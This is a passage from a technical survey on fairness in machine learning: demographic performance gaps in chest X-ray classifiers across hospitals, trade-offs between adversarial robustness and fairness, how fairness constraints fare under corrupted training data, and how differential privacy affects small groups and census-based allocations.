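Among Boston patients under 40, the typical classifier raised fewer false alarms for Hispanic patients than for white patients, but it also missed the finding more often. It wrongly flagged 13% of X-rays without the finding for Hispanic patients, compared with 28% for white patients. It correctly flagged 50% of X-rays with the finding for Hispanic patients, compared with 70% for white patients.

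The absence of significant AUROC differences does not rule out moderate ones. In the Boston data, a difference had to reach about 0.08 to count as significant, and the median observed difference was 0.06. For age, the ranking did differ within hospitals in 64 of the 117 classifiers. The classifiers also learned from pooled data that included both hospitals, so the comparison did not test whether fairness transfers to a new hospital.

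When Lotfinia and colleagues pooled the test patients of all hospitals, significant AUROC differences between race groups appeared in 40 classifiers, and the median difference in false positives rose to 21 per 100. All the Hispanic patients came from Boston and most of the Asian patients from California, so comparing races in the pooled data partly meant comparing hospitals.

The merged outside test set in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* has the same weakness when comparing age groups. According to the paper's published counts, the two Maryland collections supply about 40% of the images of 18- to 40-year-olds but less than 2% of the images of patients over 80. Some of the age gaps the paper reports may therefore reflect differences between hospitals. Only the Californian collection records race, so the race comparisons avoid this problem but cover just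 one outside hospital.

If many gaps arise at the threshold, a hospital could reduce them by setting its own threshold for each group, without retraining the model. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest checking the threshold first but did not test this approach. The hospital would need enough local patients with known diagnoses, since a threshold chosen elsewhere may not suit it. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, found that specificity, the share of healthy patients a model correctly clears, fell by up to 24% at outside sites, while sensitivity stayed above 85% in most tests.

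A model's performance can differ between scanners as well as between demographic groups. A brain-scan model described in *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) performed similarly across age, sex and race in most tests, and the main differences were between makes of scanner. Most of the training scans came from one manufacturer's machines. If hospitals with different scanners serve different populations, the model would also perform differently across groups of patients.

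*FairGen* (2026) added synthetic images for underrepresented groups and tested this approach on three outside collections. Accuracy held up, but fairness improved on only some measures.

### Does it help to encode less?

A developer with data from only one hospital still has to choose a model for use elsewhere. Yang and colleagues compared eight rules for making that choice. They first discarded models whose AUROC was more than 5% below that of the best standard model. Then, for each of 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and attribute, they measured how much larger the chosen model's fairness gap was than the smallest gap any model achieved. Choosing the model that encoded the least information about the attribute led, on average, to smaller fairness gaps on outside data than choosing the model with the smallest gap at the original hospital. Among the training methods, ordinary adversarial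 removal of attribute information did best.

This is consistent with Jones and colleagues' theoretical argument that removing group information is useless or harmful, because that argument applies only when the training data and the data in use have the same distribution. These hospitals differed significantly in disease rates and images for most demographic groups. Removal can then help in the way Makar and D'Amour describe, because a model that does not use sex does not rely on an association between sex and disease that has changed.

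The theory also concerns how accurate a model can be, while the selection rule is designed only to find a small gap. A model can have smaller gaps than its competitors and still be less accurate for every group, and the 5% allowance permits this. Petersen and colleagues' objection also stands, because Yang and colleagues measured encoding at the hospital where the model was trained, and a network that doesn't encode patients' age in Boston may encode it in Spain.

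Chance may explain part of the result, because choosing the model with the smallest of many estimated gaps favours models that were lucky in the home test. The Boston test set has 5,027 images of Black women, and about 170 of them would show a collapsed lung if the condition were as common among them as overall. An underdiagnosis rate estimated from so few images is uncertain by about 3 or 4 percentage points. Estimates of the amount of encoded information can use every image in the test set, so choosing models by that measure is less affected by chance.

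The published P-value for the comparison between the two rules, $9.6 \times 10^{-94}$, greatly overstates the evidence. A rank test on two sets of 42 values cannot give a P-value below about $10^{-24}$, so the calculation must have used more values, presumably the team's 1,000 random resamples of the results. Drawing more resamples can shrink such a P-value without adding data. The 42 settings also share models and images, and only 8 of them involve race.

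Two studies from 2026 removed group information from foundation models. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) erased the age, sex and race information that a linear classifier can read from the representations of two models, then retrained the disease classifiers on the Californian X-rays. The gap in underdiagnosis between patients under 40 and the largest age group fell from 16.7 to 5.4 points with the first model and from 13.6 to 10.1 points with the second. AUROC fell by about 0.02 and 0.01, respectively. With the first model, patients aged 80 and over were underdiagnosed slightly less often than the largest age group before the erasure and slightly more often after it. The results for race were too uncertain to interpret.

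Kim and colleagues found no such benefit in the Boston data. Removing age together with heart failure and atrial fibrillation lowered the AUROC of disease classifiers by 0.026 and did not narrow the gaps between age groups or between the sexes. They also report that the gap between race groups averaged 0.069, at least 30 times the effect of removing race information. Part of that gap may be due to chance, since Lotfinia and colleagues calculated that samples from the same hospital would show a median difference of 0.046 even if the model ranked every group equally well.

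The two results on age are compatible because Kim and colleagues compared AUROC, while Askari and Golnari compared errors at a fixed threshold. Erasing age can move a whole group's scores up or down, which changes how many of its patients fall below the threshold but barely changes their ranking. Both studies trained and tested on data from the same hospital, so neither shows whether removing group information from a foundation model would keep it fair at another.

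## Does resistance to adversarial inputs come at the expense of some groups?

The shifts in the last section changed whole populations of patients. A model can also fail on a single image that somebody has altered slightly. An adversarial example is an input with a change, often too small for a person to notice, that makes the model give a wrong answer. The usual defence is adversarial training, which looks for the model $f$ that solves

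$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le r}\ell\big(f(X+\delta),Y\big)\Big].$$

For each training image, an algorithm searches within the radius $r$ for the change $\delta$ that raises the loss most. The model then learns from the altered image with the original label, which teaches it to give the same answer throughout a small region around each image. This invariance reduces accuracy more for some classes and groups than for others.

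### Images that lie too close together

Suppose a healthy patient's X-ray and a sick patient's X-ray are 0.3 apart, in the distance that defines the radius. No model can classify both correctly and also keep its prediction constant within 0.2 of each, because the image halfway between them is 0.15 from both, and the model would have to label it both healthy and sick. In general, if two images with different labels are $d$ apart, the radius must be below $d/2$ for a model to meet both requirements.

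Now suppose the closest such pair is 0.3 apart among women and 0.6 apart among men, and that women's images are far from men's. With a radius of 0.1, a model can be correct and constant for everyone. With a radius of 0.2, it must fail for some women but need not fail for any men. No training method can avoid this, because it follows from the data and the choice of distance. How much accuracy women lose depends on how many of their pairs are this close.

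The conflict shows up in tests only if the data contain both images of a pair. If the healthy X-ray is missing, a model can pass every robustness test and still be wrong about that patient.

### Ignoring changes that matter

This opposite failure, in which the true label changes but the prediction does not, is called excessive invariance. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) demonstrated it in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* with a reversible network, which loses no information, so it can turn its internal numbers back into an image. Only 1,000 of those numbers feed the prediction, one for each kind of object in the ImageNet photo collection. The team combined these 1,000 numbers from one photo with all the others from a second photo and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second photo, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities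 as the first.

A search method produced nearly the same effect in a conventional network, so reversibility was not the cause. Jacobsen and colleagues blame the standard training loss, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to classify the training images but not for using all of it. To fix this, they add a second classifier that tries to predict the label from the unused numbers, and they train the network to keep information about the label out of those numbers.

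Those changes were large, but in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for the same failure within the small radius that defences are meant to protect. They altered handwritten digits so that people would read a different digit, changing each pixel by at most 0.4 on a black-to-white scale of 0 to 1. Forty people then labelled the results. For 88% of the 50 images altered by hand, at least 70% of the labels gave the same new digit.

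One defence came with a mathematical proof that it would classify at least 87% of test images correctly under any change of this size. It agreed with people on 12% of the 50 handmade images. The proof is valid, but it assumes that a change of this size never alters the true digit.

Defended models did worse here than undefended ones. With changes of at most 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people on 33% of the images that people had relabelled, while a network trained to resist changes of that size agreed on none. This comparison uses few images, since only 21 of the 100 automatic attempts clearly changed people's answers. But across a range of training radii, models that had learned to resist larger changes agreed with people less often. Even models trained with a radius below 0.1 did worse than the undefended network.

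The underlying problem is that pixel distance is a poor measure of meaning. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photo with a pineapple. To another copy of the photo, they added random noise that changed the pixels by the same total amount but left the bird recognizable. A model whose prediction is constant within that radius of the original photo will miss the pineapple, while a model with a smaller radius may be fooled by the noise. They expect this in any image dataset that contains small objects. By the same reasoning, a radius that is harmless for widespread pneumonia could be large enough to allow changes that erase a small lung nodule.

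The measurements cover only handwritten digits, the only image task on which models in 2020 could resist large changes. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits reduced the problem, but models trained to resist large changes still did worse than the undefended network.

### Hard classes lose most

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photos of ten kinds of object, with the same number of photos of each. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained the same network on it with and without adversarial training.

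| Error rate | Cat | Dog | Car | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images, standard training | 11.3% | 10.0% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| Unaltered images, adversarial training | 34.8% | 26.9% | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| Images under attack, standard training | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Images under attack, adversarial training | 82.7% | 66.4% | 34.3% | 40.8% |

Adversarial training reduced accuracy most on images of cats and gave them the least protection. The network with standard training already misclassified cats six times as often as cars, although Xu and colleagues call the differences between classes under standard training negligible. Adversarial training tripled the gap between the cat and car error rates, from 9.5 to 28.7 percentage points, but left their ratio almost unchanged.

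Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found a similar pattern in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*. The worst class was about 9 percentage points less accurate than the average under standard training and about 30 points less accurate under adversarial training. Different network designs and training settings did poorly on mostly the same classes, which suggests that the cause lies in the images. Networks often confuse cats with dogs, as we would expect if the two classes lie close together.

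Xu and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model in which one class varies more than the other. Suppose a scan gives a single number. Healthy patients average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and sick patients average 6 with a standard deviation of 2, because the disease takes many forms. The two groups are the same size, and a classifier calls a patient sick if the number is above a threshold. An attacker can move the number by 1 in either direction. The threshold that minimizes errors is 2.22 without an attack and 2.66 with one.

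| | Threshold 2.22 (standard) | Threshold 2.66 (robust) |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy patients misclassified | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| Sick patients misclassified | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| Healthy patients misclassified under attack | 11.0% | 4.8% |
| Sick patients misclassified under attack | 8.3% | 12.1% |
| Average error under attack | 9.6% | 8.5% |

A move of 1 is a full standard deviation for healthy patients but only half of one for sick patients, so the attacker can push more healthy patients than sick ones across the standard threshold. Robust training therefore moves the threshold away from the healthy patients and towards the sick ones. The classifier then makes more errors on sick patients, who were already harder to classify, with or without an attack.

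This model predicts that accuracy on unaltered inputs rises for the easier class, but in CIFAR-10 it fell even for cars. *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains losses in every class, using a linear classifier that weighs many features and two classes with bell-shaped distributions of equal spread. Robust training makes the classifier give up features that an attacker can easily reverse. This lowers accuracy for both classes, and by the same amount if they are equally common.

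When one class is rarer than the other, robust training reduces accuracy more for the rare class. In one example, the common class is about 7.4 times as frequent, and there are 4 strong features and 48 weak ones. Each strong feature averages 1 in one class and -1 in the other, while each weak feature averages 0.5 and -0.5. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.75 can reverse the weak features, so the robust classifier ignores all 48. The strong features keep only a quarter of their strength under attack, so the classifier relies heavily on which class is more common. The standard classifier misclassifies less than 0.1% of either class. The robust classifier also misclassifies less than 0.1% of the common class, but it gets half of the rare class wrong, even without an attack. Rarity has a different effect in data with many extreme values, so this result does not apply to every dataset.

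### Does the disparity persist?

Stronger protection tends to come with larger differences between classes. Ma, Wang and Liu found in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness* that training with a larger perturbation radius raised average accuracy under attack but also made that accuracy vary more between classes.

*GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) measured how robustness differs between classes in 22 publicly available robust models. For each class, the score is the average of a guaranteed lower bound on how much an image must change to alter the prediction. Cats had the lowest score in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models, and dogs had the lowest in the other four. In two of the five ImageNet models, at least one class had a score that rounded to 0.000.

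They conclude that more robust models are more unequal, but this depends on the measure. Across 17 CIFAR-10 models, a model's average score has a rank correlation of 0.90 with the gap between its best and worst classes, but −0.81 with the Gini coefficient they also report, which measures inequality relative to the average. In the model with the highest average, cats score 0.335 and cars 0.654. In one of the models with the smallest gaps, no class scores above 0.158, so cats do better in the model with the larger gap. The CIFAR-10 models date from about 2019 to 2021, so these results show that the disparity is common among public models but not whether newer training methods have reduced it.

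Many methods try to narrow the differences in robustness between classes. Xu and colleagues' method gives more weight to classes with high errors, and others vary the strength of the training attack by class. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) adjusts the confidence of the training labels for each class. *FERD* (2025) proposes a way to pass robustness from one network to another while narrowing these differences, but still treats them as an inevitable result of improving overall robustness. Hu and colleagues' balanced case is a counterexample to that claim, but it assumes that the classes are equally common and equally varied.

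The gap can also narrow partly because average accuracy falls. Benz and colleagues gave more weight to each class whose accuracy was below average, which cut the worst class's shortfall under attack from more than 30 points to about 15. Under attack, accuracy on cats rose by about 7 points, but average accuracy fell from 48.8% to 40.2%, so the fall in the average narrowed the gap more than the gain for cats did.

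### Men and women in income data

A performance gap between classes, such as cats and cars, need not produce a gap between demographic groups. If sick patients are the harder class, an adversarially trained model may miss more of them, but it will miss sick women and sick men equally often unless something else differs between the sexes, such as how visible the disease is. Most methods for making adversarial training fairer equalize performance across image classes, so they do not directly address gaps between groups of people.

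Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, measured the effect on men and women in the Adult income data, using models that did not have sex as an input. The attack could change six numerical features, such as age and weekly hours, by up to 0.3 standard deviations. They also tested adversarial training with a parity limit, which allowed men's and women's average predicted probabilities to differ by at most about 12 points. The table gives their results for a small neural network, averaged over three runs. "Balanced accuracy" is the average of the accuracy on high earners and on everyone else. Each cell gives the value first without an attack and then with one.

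| Training | Balanced accuracy | Men's flag rate minus women's (points) | Men's detection rate minus women's (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.3% / 62.8% | 18.6 / 24.2 | 8.0 / 6.4 |
| Adversarial | 77.5% / 74.2% | 18.3 / 18.9 | 8.7 / 9.9 |
| Adversarial with parity limit | 74.3% / 71.1% | 10.0 / 9.6 | −8.7 / −9.8 |

Under standard training, the attack widened the gap in flag rates by 5.6 points. Adversarial training prevented about 90% of this widening but left the original gap in place. That gap is close to the difference in recorded base rates, so there is no reason to expect it to shrink when a model is trained to predict the same records more robustly.

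Here, robustness protected fairness. In *On the Alignment between Fairness and Accuracy*, Chai, Jang and colleagues (2025) likewise warn that a model that seems fair can treat groups very differently after small changes to its inputs. *To be Robust and to be Fair* (2023) gives a theoretical reason why ordinary adversarial training helps. For some groups, the same input change that makes a prediction wrong also widens the gap between groups.

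Other results on the same data are less favourable. In Rivas and Frank's simpler model, a logistic regression, adversarial training widened the gap in detection rates on unaltered data from 12.2 to 17.3 points, although these gaps varied by 4 to 5 points between runs. They also cite an earlier study by Sooksatra and Rivas (2021), in which adversarial training worsened a measure based on equalized odds.

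The parity limit nearly halved the gap in flag rates, but it also reversed the gap in detection rates. Men's detection rate fell by 11.2 points and women's rose by 6.2, turning an 8.7-point lead for men into an equal lead for women. Some shift like this was likely, because demographic parity and equal detection rates often conflict when base rates differ. The gap in flag rates narrowed mostly because men's flag rate fell by 6.4 points, while women's rose by 1.8.

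Tighter parity limits reduced accuracy more. In the logistic regression, going from the loosest limit to the tightest cut the flag-rate gap under attack from 15.4 points to 0.3, but also lowered balanced accuracy from 70.7% to 59.0%. Rivas and Frank did not test a parity limit without adversarial training, so the study doesn't show how much of this loss comes from combining the two goals.

### When fairness makes a model easier to fool

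Making a model fairer can also make it less robust. *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (Tran, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) defines fairness as equal error rates across groups and examines how it affects robustness. Its theory uses the same kind of model as the scan example. In that example, giving healthy and sick patients the same error rate requires lowering the threshold from 2.22 to 2.00, where 2.3% of each group is misclassified. This change raises the average error under attack from 9.6% to 11.3%. Robust training raised the threshold to 2.66, so fairness and robustness require moving it in opposite directions.

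Tran and colleagues prove that this happens whenever one class varies more than the other, provided the radius and the difference in variation stay within certain limits. The fair threshold is also closer to the patients, on average, than any other threshold between the two class averages, so small changes can flip more predictions. But the proof treats the outcome as the protected group. Equal error rates for the sick and the healthy are not what most people mean by fairness, and the proof does not cover groups such as women and men, which each include both sick and healthy patients.

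Their experiments come closer to real groups but don't fully solve this problem. They trained networks on photos of faces to predict ethnicity or age range, and used the same categories as the protected groups. A stronger fairness penalty reduced the differences in error between groups, but it raised the overall error and moved images closer to the decision boundary. The share of correct predictions that an attack could flip was up to 9% larger than without the penalty.

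Combining the penalty with adversarial training restored some of the lost robustness but considerably reduced accuracy on unaltered photos. Changing the loss function reduced accuracy less. Ordinary losses grow without limit as a prediction gets worse, so a few badly misclassified images can move the decision boundary closer to other people's images. Capping the loss at 1 limits the influence of the misclassified images, and fair models trained this way were less vulnerable.

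A fairness correction may make the group it is meant to help more vulnerable to adversarial inputs. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025), which reviews conflicts between goals such as fairness and robustness, notes that this can happen when training gives an underrepresented group more influence.

### Corrupted training data

Fairness constraints can also make a model more sensitive to errors or manipulation in its training data. Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) studied this for equalized odds in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*. The more strictly they enforced equalized odds, the more accuracy a model could lose when trained on corrupted data, with the largest loss under exact equality. Although the resulting models looked fair on the training data, they could be less fair on clean test data than models trained without a fairness constraint.

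The general reason is that a fairness constraint gives a small group as much say as a large one, so a few bad records in the small group can affect predictions for everyone. Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, put a number on this. If a share $\alpha$ of all the data is corrupt, the apparent flag rate of a group that makes up a share $s$ of the population can change by at most

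$$\frac{\alpha}{(1-\alpha)s+\alpha}.$$

If 1% of the data is corrupt, this is about 2 percentage points for a group that makes up half the population, and about 17 points for a group that makes up 5%. A fair model can then look very unfair to the small group, and a training method that tries to correct the apparent unfairness will do damage.

The maximum damage depends on the criterion. Blum and colleagues worked out the largest loss of accuracy that corruption can force, assuming unlimited data.

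| Criterion | Worst-case loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | Proportional to $\alpha$ |
| Demographic parity | Proportional to $\alpha$ |
| Calibration by group | At most proportional to $\alpha$ |
| Equal opportunity | Proportional to $\sqrt{\alpha}$ |
| Equalized odds | Can be large even when $\alpha$ is small |

If 1% of the data is corrupt, $\sqrt{\alpha}$ is 10%, so equal opportunity can be much more fragile than demographic parity. Equalized odds, which protected Makar and D'Amour's model against a change of hospital, offers the weakest guarantee here. These guarantees cover the worst case, and ordinary recording errors may do far less harm than an attacker who knows the training method.

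The favourable results for demographic parity and equal opportunity also depend on randomised decisions. Konstantinov and Lampert showed in 2021 that the loss can be large for both criteria if the model must come from a fixed set of rules. Blum and colleagues avoid this by disregarding some people's features and deciding their cases with a weighted coin toss. Two patients with identical X-rays could then get different answers, which a hospital would find hard to justify.

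## Does protecting each person's data hurt small groups?

A fairness constraint gives each record in a small group more influence over the model, which is why a few corrupted records can do so much damage, as the last section showed. Differential privacy puts the same low limit on every record's influence, so a model can still learn a lot from thousands of similar records but may learn very little from five.

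### What five patients can teach a model

Suppose a hospital trains its model with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, and five patients share a rare pattern. One record can multiply the probability of any result by at most $e^{0.1}$, so five records can multiply it by at most $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65. If a model trained without these patients has a 30% chance of being right about the next patient like them, a model trained with them has at most about a 49% chance. With 50 such patients, the maximum factor is about 148, and the limit hardly matters. The factor is the same for five patients if $\varepsilon = 1$, so this formal limit is severe only when $\varepsilon$ times the number of patients is small.

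Errors are less likely for people who share a pattern with more people. *How unfair is private learning?* (Sanyal, Hu and Yang, 2022) illustrates this with a simple private algorithm. The algorithm flips each yes-or-no label at random, with a probability of about 47.5% if $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and then predicts the majority label for each pattern. If all patients with a pattern have the same true label, the chance of error is as follows.

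| Patients who share the pattern | Chance of a wrong prediction |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 100 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 6% |
| 6,000 | less than 0.01% |

### Clipping and noise

Engineers often train private neural networks with a method called DP-SGD. In ordinary training, the computer works through small batches of examples. For each example it calculates a gradient $g_i$, which shows how to change the model's parameters to reduce the loss on that example, and it then moves the parameters according to the batch's average. DP-SGD replaces that average with

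$$\frac{1}{b}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{b} g_i \cdot \min\Big(1, \frac{S}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\Big) + \text{random noise}\right),$$

where $b$ is the number of examples in the batch. Clipping shortens every gradient longer than $S$, so that no example can move the model far. The noise then hides the influence that each example still has.

Clipping and noise both affect rare groups more than common ones. A network soon fits the common examples, and their gradients shrink. It still fits the rare examples badly, so their gradients stay large and clipping removes most of their magnitude. The amount of noise is the same regardless of what is in the batch, so it obscures the contribution of two or three rare examples more easily than that of thirty common ones.

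In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) used handwritten digits to measure how privacy affects accuracy on a small group. They cut the number of eights in the training data from 5,851 to 500 and left about 6,000 of each other digit. Without privacy, the network recognized 97% of eights and 99% of twos. With DP-SGD at $\varepsilon = 6.23$, it recognized 77% of eights and 98% of twos.

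Clipping alone or noise alone lowered accuracy on eights only to 93%. Clipped gradients still moved the model in the right direction when no noise was added, and the eights' large unclipped gradients were probably strong enough to overcome the noise. The gap between the two digits was at least 20 points at every privacy level tested. Larger batches narrowed the gap but raised $\varepsilon$, and longer training did not help.

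The same pattern appeared in photographs of faces and in tweets, but these tests are harder to interpret than the digit experiment, which changed only the number of examples. The 29,500 lighter-skinned faces came from one collection and the 500 darker-skinned faces from another, so the network may have struggled with the type of photograph. In the tweet test, 90% of the tweets contained a special emoji, added to speed up training, that revealed both the sentiment and the dialect. The lower accuracy on African-American English may therefore show mainly that the network failed to learn a rare emoji.

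They also trained a small language model to predict the next word in posts by 80,000 Reddit users, clipping each user's total contribution. The private and ordinary models were both right about 18% of the time, but the private model used fewer different words. It was less accurate than the ordinary model for users with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words and more accurate for users with very small vocabularies. The private model had only 10 million parameters, and its $\varepsilon$ was above 10, so the result may not apply to today's much larger language models.

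### Why rare cases need memorizing

Better training methods may reduce these losses, but Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that some loss is unavoidable. Feldman measures how far an algorithm memorizes a training example $i$ by how much the example improves the prediction for itself:

$$\text{mem}(i) = P[h(x_i) = y_i \mid \text{trained with } i] - P[h(x_i) = y_i \mid \text{trained without } i].$$

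Differential privacy limits this difference to at most $e^{\varepsilon} - 1 + \delta$, which is about 0.1 when $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

Suppose one patient among 50,000 has a pattern that no other patient shares. The pattern may be so rare that the hospital will never see it again, or it may occur about once in every 50,000 patients. Memorizing it helps with future patients only in the second case, but the algorithm can't distinguish the two cases from a single record, so the most accurate algorithm memorizes the pattern in both. This matters when the data have a long tail, meaning many patterns that are rare individually but common in total.

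One of Feldman's examples has 50,000 records, 50,000 possible patterns and ten equally likely labels. The second most common pattern occurs half as often as the most common, the third most common occurs a third as often, and so on. About 17% of the records have a pattern that appears only once. The best algorithm has an error rate of about 15%, while one that fails to fit those records has an error rate of about 22%.

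A limit on memorization can therefore reduce accuracy more for some groups than for others. Feldman calculated the loss of accuracy for three groups under the same limit, which corresponds to an $\varepsilon$ of about 1.8.

| Records in the group | Possible patterns | Lowest achievable error | Added error from the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 5,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
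| 50,000 | 25,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

The group with 10,000 records loses more because it is small, and the group with 25,000 patterns loses more because its members are varied. A small group whose members resemble one another may lose little. That could explain why Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's privately trained network for recognizing plants and animals did well on reptiles, although it was trained on few images of them.

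These calculations assume that knowing the label of one pattern doesn't help predict the label of another. A network that can work out rare cases from common ones needs to memorize less. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports that experiments on images and text support Feldman's theory, but says it is unclear how far the theory applies to more typical datasets. It also notes that memorization can reduce accuracy when many labels are wrong. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorizing rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of features.

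### A minority made of many small subgroups

Sanyal and colleagues apply this reasoning to a minority made up of many small subgroups. They prove that if $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta$ is small, any private algorithm has more than a one-in-six chance of misclassifying a subgroup with at most five records. The result assumes that the two labels are equally likely and that the other subgroups provide no information about the right one. If such subgroups make up 20% of the population and the model makes no other mistakes, a one-in-six error rate on them gives an overall error rate of only 3.3%.

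They also state a theorem with a larger gap, in which the minority's error rate is at least 50 points above an overall rate of at most 2.5%. But it assumes an algorithm that never errs on a subgroup with two or more records, and no algorithm can do this at the stated privacy level unless other records reveal the answer. If both labels in a subgroup of two changed, the algorithm would have to change its prediction with certainty, but at that privacy level, changing two records can raise the probability of the new answer from zero to only about 4%.

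In experiments on face photographs, small pictures of objects and law-school records, stricter privacy widened the minority's accuracy gap as long as the model was accurate overall. With very strict privacy, the gap closed again for the object pictures and law-school records because the model did badly for everyone, which is an extreme case of levelling down.

Here too, subgroup size alone did not explain the loss of accuracy. Sanyal and colleagues divided the face photographs into subgroups in two ways, each using a different set of 11 traits. The subgroups had similar sizes in both divisions, but private training greatly reduced accuracy for the small subgroups in only one.

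### Can a private model be exactly fair?

*On the compatibility of privacy and fairness* (Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues, 2019) showed that privacy can rule out exactly equal error rates even when the algorithm knows the whole population. It also claimed that no private algorithm with $\delta = 0$ that guarantees equal opportunity can be more accurate than a model that gives everyone the same answer. *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Agarwal) found an error in the proof of that claim and proved a stronger version, which also covers demographic parity, equalized odds and approximate fairness.

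1. If an algorithm with $\delta = 0$ has any chance of producing a certain model from one dataset, it must have some chance of producing it after one record changes. Otherwise a positive probability would have to be at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times zero.
2. We can turn any dataset into any other by changing one record at a time. Every model the algorithm might produce from one dataset could therefore also come from any other.
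3. If the algorithm guarantees fairness, each of these models must be fair in every possible population.
4. Suppose that a model flags one woman's X-ray but not one man's. In a population where all women have X-rays like hers and all men have X-rays like his, it flags every woman and no man. Only a model that gives everyone the same answer is fair in every population.

The result holds for any $\varepsilon$, even one so large that the privacy guarantee is practically worthless. The conflict comes from demanding that the algorithm never produce an unfair model for any population, and it can disappear if we relax one of the conditions. Cummings and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that is private and, with high probability, approximately fair and useful. *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens* (2021) points out that two earlier algorithms for equalized odds avoid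 the impossibility result because they allow a positive $\delta$.

*Differentially Private Fair Binary Classifications* (2024) proves that one private method comes close to demographic parity if the dataset is large enough and neither group is very small. The second condition excludes many of the groups that could be harmed most. Fairness requirements can also reduce accuracy even without privacy protection. *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (2021) shows that for some populations, no model that satisfies exact equal opportunity can be more accurate than one that gives everyone the same answer.

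### Large groups lose little

Mangold, Perrot and colleagues (2022), in *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification*, consider most of these impossibility results unrealistic. They ask instead how much privacy can change a model's fairness. The noise moves the model's parameters by a distance that shrinks as the dataset grows. A small move changes the predictions only for people close to the decision boundary, so it can't change any group's error rate by much. For a model with $k$ parameters and $n$ training records, the largest possible change in fairness is roughly proportional to

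$$\frac{\sqrt{k}}{n\,\varepsilon}.$$

They calculated the limit for simple models with $\varepsilon = 1$, comparing women and men. With 182,339 face records, privacy could change the equalized odds measure by at most 0.0975, or about 10 percentage points. With 1,498,050 census records, it could change the measure by at most 0.0026. These limits hold with 99% probability, and the observed changes were smaller.

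This result is compatible with Sanyal and colleagues' findings. Women and men each make up a large share of the data, so a dataset ten times larger has about ten times as many of each. In their theory, a larger dataset also contains more rare subgroups, so each of them still has only a few records. Mangold and colleagues' proof covers models such as logistic regression, but not deep neural networks. It also limits only how much adding privacy changes fairness, so a model that was already unfair can stay just as unfair.

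### Reducing the disparity

The usual remedies for rare groups are hard to combine with privacy. Repeating each of the 500 eights twelve times would balance the digit data, but every eight would then influence the model twelve times. With the same noise, the privacy guarantee for each eight would weaken from $\varepsilon$ to $12\varepsilon$.

Feldman suggests setting a different $\varepsilon$ for each group, if the gain in accuracy justifies the extra risk. Members of small groups would then give up privacy for accuracy that others get without doing so. Watson (2026), in *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI*, complains that research has concentrated on how much privacy protection reduces accuracy and neglected how it affects fairness.

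Enforcing fairness can also reduce privacy. In *On the privacy risks of algorithmic fairness*, Chang and Shokri tested this with membership inference attacks, in which an attacker tries to guess whether a person's record was in the training data. Mangold and colleagues report that Chang and Shokri found fairness constraints can make a model leak more about the disadvantaged group. We would expect this if the constraints give each of that group's records more influence on the model.

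Binkyte and colleagues are more optimistic and describe fairness and privacy as "often mutually reinforcing". Differential privacy, which requires similar datasets to produce similar models, mathematically resembles individual fairness, which requires similar people to receive similar predictions. But this resemblance does not guarantee equal accuracy for small groups.

### Sharing out money and seats

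Privacy noise can affect public decisions even when no one trains a model. The US Census Bureau planned to use differential privacy for the 2020 census, and governments use census counts to distribute money and political rights. In *Fair Decision Making Using Privacy-Protected Data*, Pujol, McKenna and colleagues (2019) simulated three such decisions with public data.

One was the Title I programme, which gives school districts federal money based on how many disadvantaged children they have. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, some districts received more than 500 times their proportional share and others less than half of it. With $\varepsilon = 10$, the disparities remained but were much smaller. Abowd and Schmutte also use Title I as an example in *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* (2018), where they argue that society has to weigh misallocated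 money against lost privacy.

Adding noise of the same size to every district's count can favour small districts on average. Suppose that an agency adds noise averaging 1,000 children in either direction and replaces negative counts with zero. A district with 10 eligible children then has a count of zero about half the time, but its average count is about 505. A district with 20,000 still averages about 20,000. If a fixed budget is divided according to these counts, small districts gain on average and large ones lose, but in any one year a district with 10 eligible children has about an even chance of getting nothing.

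In the second simulation, the noise affected which places had to print election materials in minority languages. Some places that qualified were much more likely than others to lose these materials, especially when the privacy protection was strict.

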